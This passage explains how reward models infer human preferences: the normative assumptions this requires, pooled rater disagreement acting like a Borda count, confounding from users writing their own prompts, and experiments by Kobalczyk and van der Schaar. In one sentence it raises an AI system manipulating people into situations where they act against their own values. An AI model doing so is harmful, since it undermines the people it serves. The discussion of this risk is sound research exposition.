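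They conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. The standard reward model, for example, assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. This is plausible when a rater compares two short answers on a familiar subject. But if raters often choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the model will treat length as something they value.

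People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so researchers could collect these judgments and assume they are usually right. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the judgments vary between cultures, and that people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They also propose that an AI system may be manipulating people if it pushes them into situations where they act badly by their own values. This test faces the same difficulty, because applying it first requires separating people's values from their mistakes.

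### Raters who disagree

So far, we have assumed that all raters have the same values. Suppose a developer pools their choices and finds that raters choose a blunt answer over a gentle one half of the time. Everyone may be indifferent, or half of the raters may always want the blunt answer and the other half the gentle one. The pooled data are the same in both cases, and the model gives both answers the same reward. In the second case, the developer could satisfy everyone by giving different people different answers, but couldn't tell this from the pooled data.

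Pooling also applies a voting rule that perhaps nobody chose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over raters' hidden differences amounts to the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win across all comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often, the results are as follows.

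| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B receives the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. B may be a good compromise, since 40% of raters think A is the worst answer. But A would have come first if the developer had never shown raters C. The estimated reward depends on which answers the developer included, as well as on what raters value.

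### Who writes the prompts

Many companies collect preferences by asking users to compare two answers to questions the users wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this causes confounding, because a person's background can affect both what they ask and which answers they like. Their example is a medical chatbot with expert and non-expert users. Suppose experts prefer a technical answer 80% of the time and non-experts prefer one 20% of the time, whatever the question. Suppose also that experts write 90% of the questions about rare diseases and 10% of the questions about common ones.

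| | Rare diseases | Common diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Technical answer preferred, users rate answers to their own questions | 74% | 26% |
| Technical answer preferred, questions assigned at random to equal numbers of experts and others | 50% | 50% |
| Technical answer preferred by non-experts | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, questions about rare diseases seem to call for technical answers. A model trained on these data would give a technical answer to a worried patient who asks about a rare disease, although such patients usually prefer a plain one. Assigning questions at random removes the false link between topic and style, but it doesn't reveal the disagreement between experts and other people. That requires a record of who each rater is.

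Such a record may not be enough either. If only experts ever asked about rare diseases, positivity would fail, because nobody else would have rated those answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful answers were, others judged how harmless they were, and the two groups saw very different prompts. They used a version with artificial labels for the missing combinations, so they could check a reward model's predictions for those combinations, such as a helpfulness rater seeing a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior.

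Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested three reward models. When each group's training data contained only its own type of prompt, all three were just under 55% accurate on the other type, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the overlap between the groups' prompts increased. It also improved when the model had to represent the text separately from the rater's goal, and further when training discouraged that representation from revealing the goal, but no design worked well without overlap. The experiment gave the models each rater's goal, which companies usually don't know. The researchers suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from demographic information or past behavior.

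Correlated features of the answers can also be hard to separate. In another experiment, the true reward depended on how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions. Reward models were tested on pairs of answers from data where these two features were negatively correlated. The model identified the better answer in 64.5% of pairs when the features were uncorrelated in its training data, but in only 57.8% when their correlation in training was 0.9. The correlation in the original dataset was 0.63. With unlimited data, the model could still separate the features because they are not perfectly correlated, but developers can do this more efficiently by creating answers that are truthful but ignore the instructions, and answers that follow the instructions but contain errors.
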